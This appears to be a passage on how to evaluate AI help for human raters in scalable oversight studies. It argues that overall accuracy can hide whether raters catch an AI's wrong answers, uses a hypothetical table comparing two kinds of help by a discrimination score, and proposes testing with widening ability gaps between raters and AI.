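The most relevant tests use questions that raters cannot answer unaided but that experts can, as in the studies by Recchia and colleagues. Researchers should compare the assisted raters with the AI alone as well as with unassisted raters, and report separately how they do when the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy can hide the difference that matters. Here are two hypothetical kinds of help, with an AI that is right 75% of the time:

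| Help | AI's correct answers accepted | AI's wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 15% | 75% | 0.10 |
| B | 80% | 60% | 75% | 0.40 |

With help A, raters mostly defer to the AI. With help B, they reject some correct answers but catch most of the wrong ones, and the training signal is four times as strong. With either kind of help, raters are only as accurate as if they had accepted every answer, so a study that reported only accuracy would show no benefit from either.

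Such tests still depend on experts who know the answers. For work that no expert can check, researchers could only repeat the tests with steadily larger gaps in ability between the raters and the AI, and see whether the AI's help remains useful. If the benefit shrinks as the gap grows, better results on today's tasks would give little reason to rely on that help for such work.
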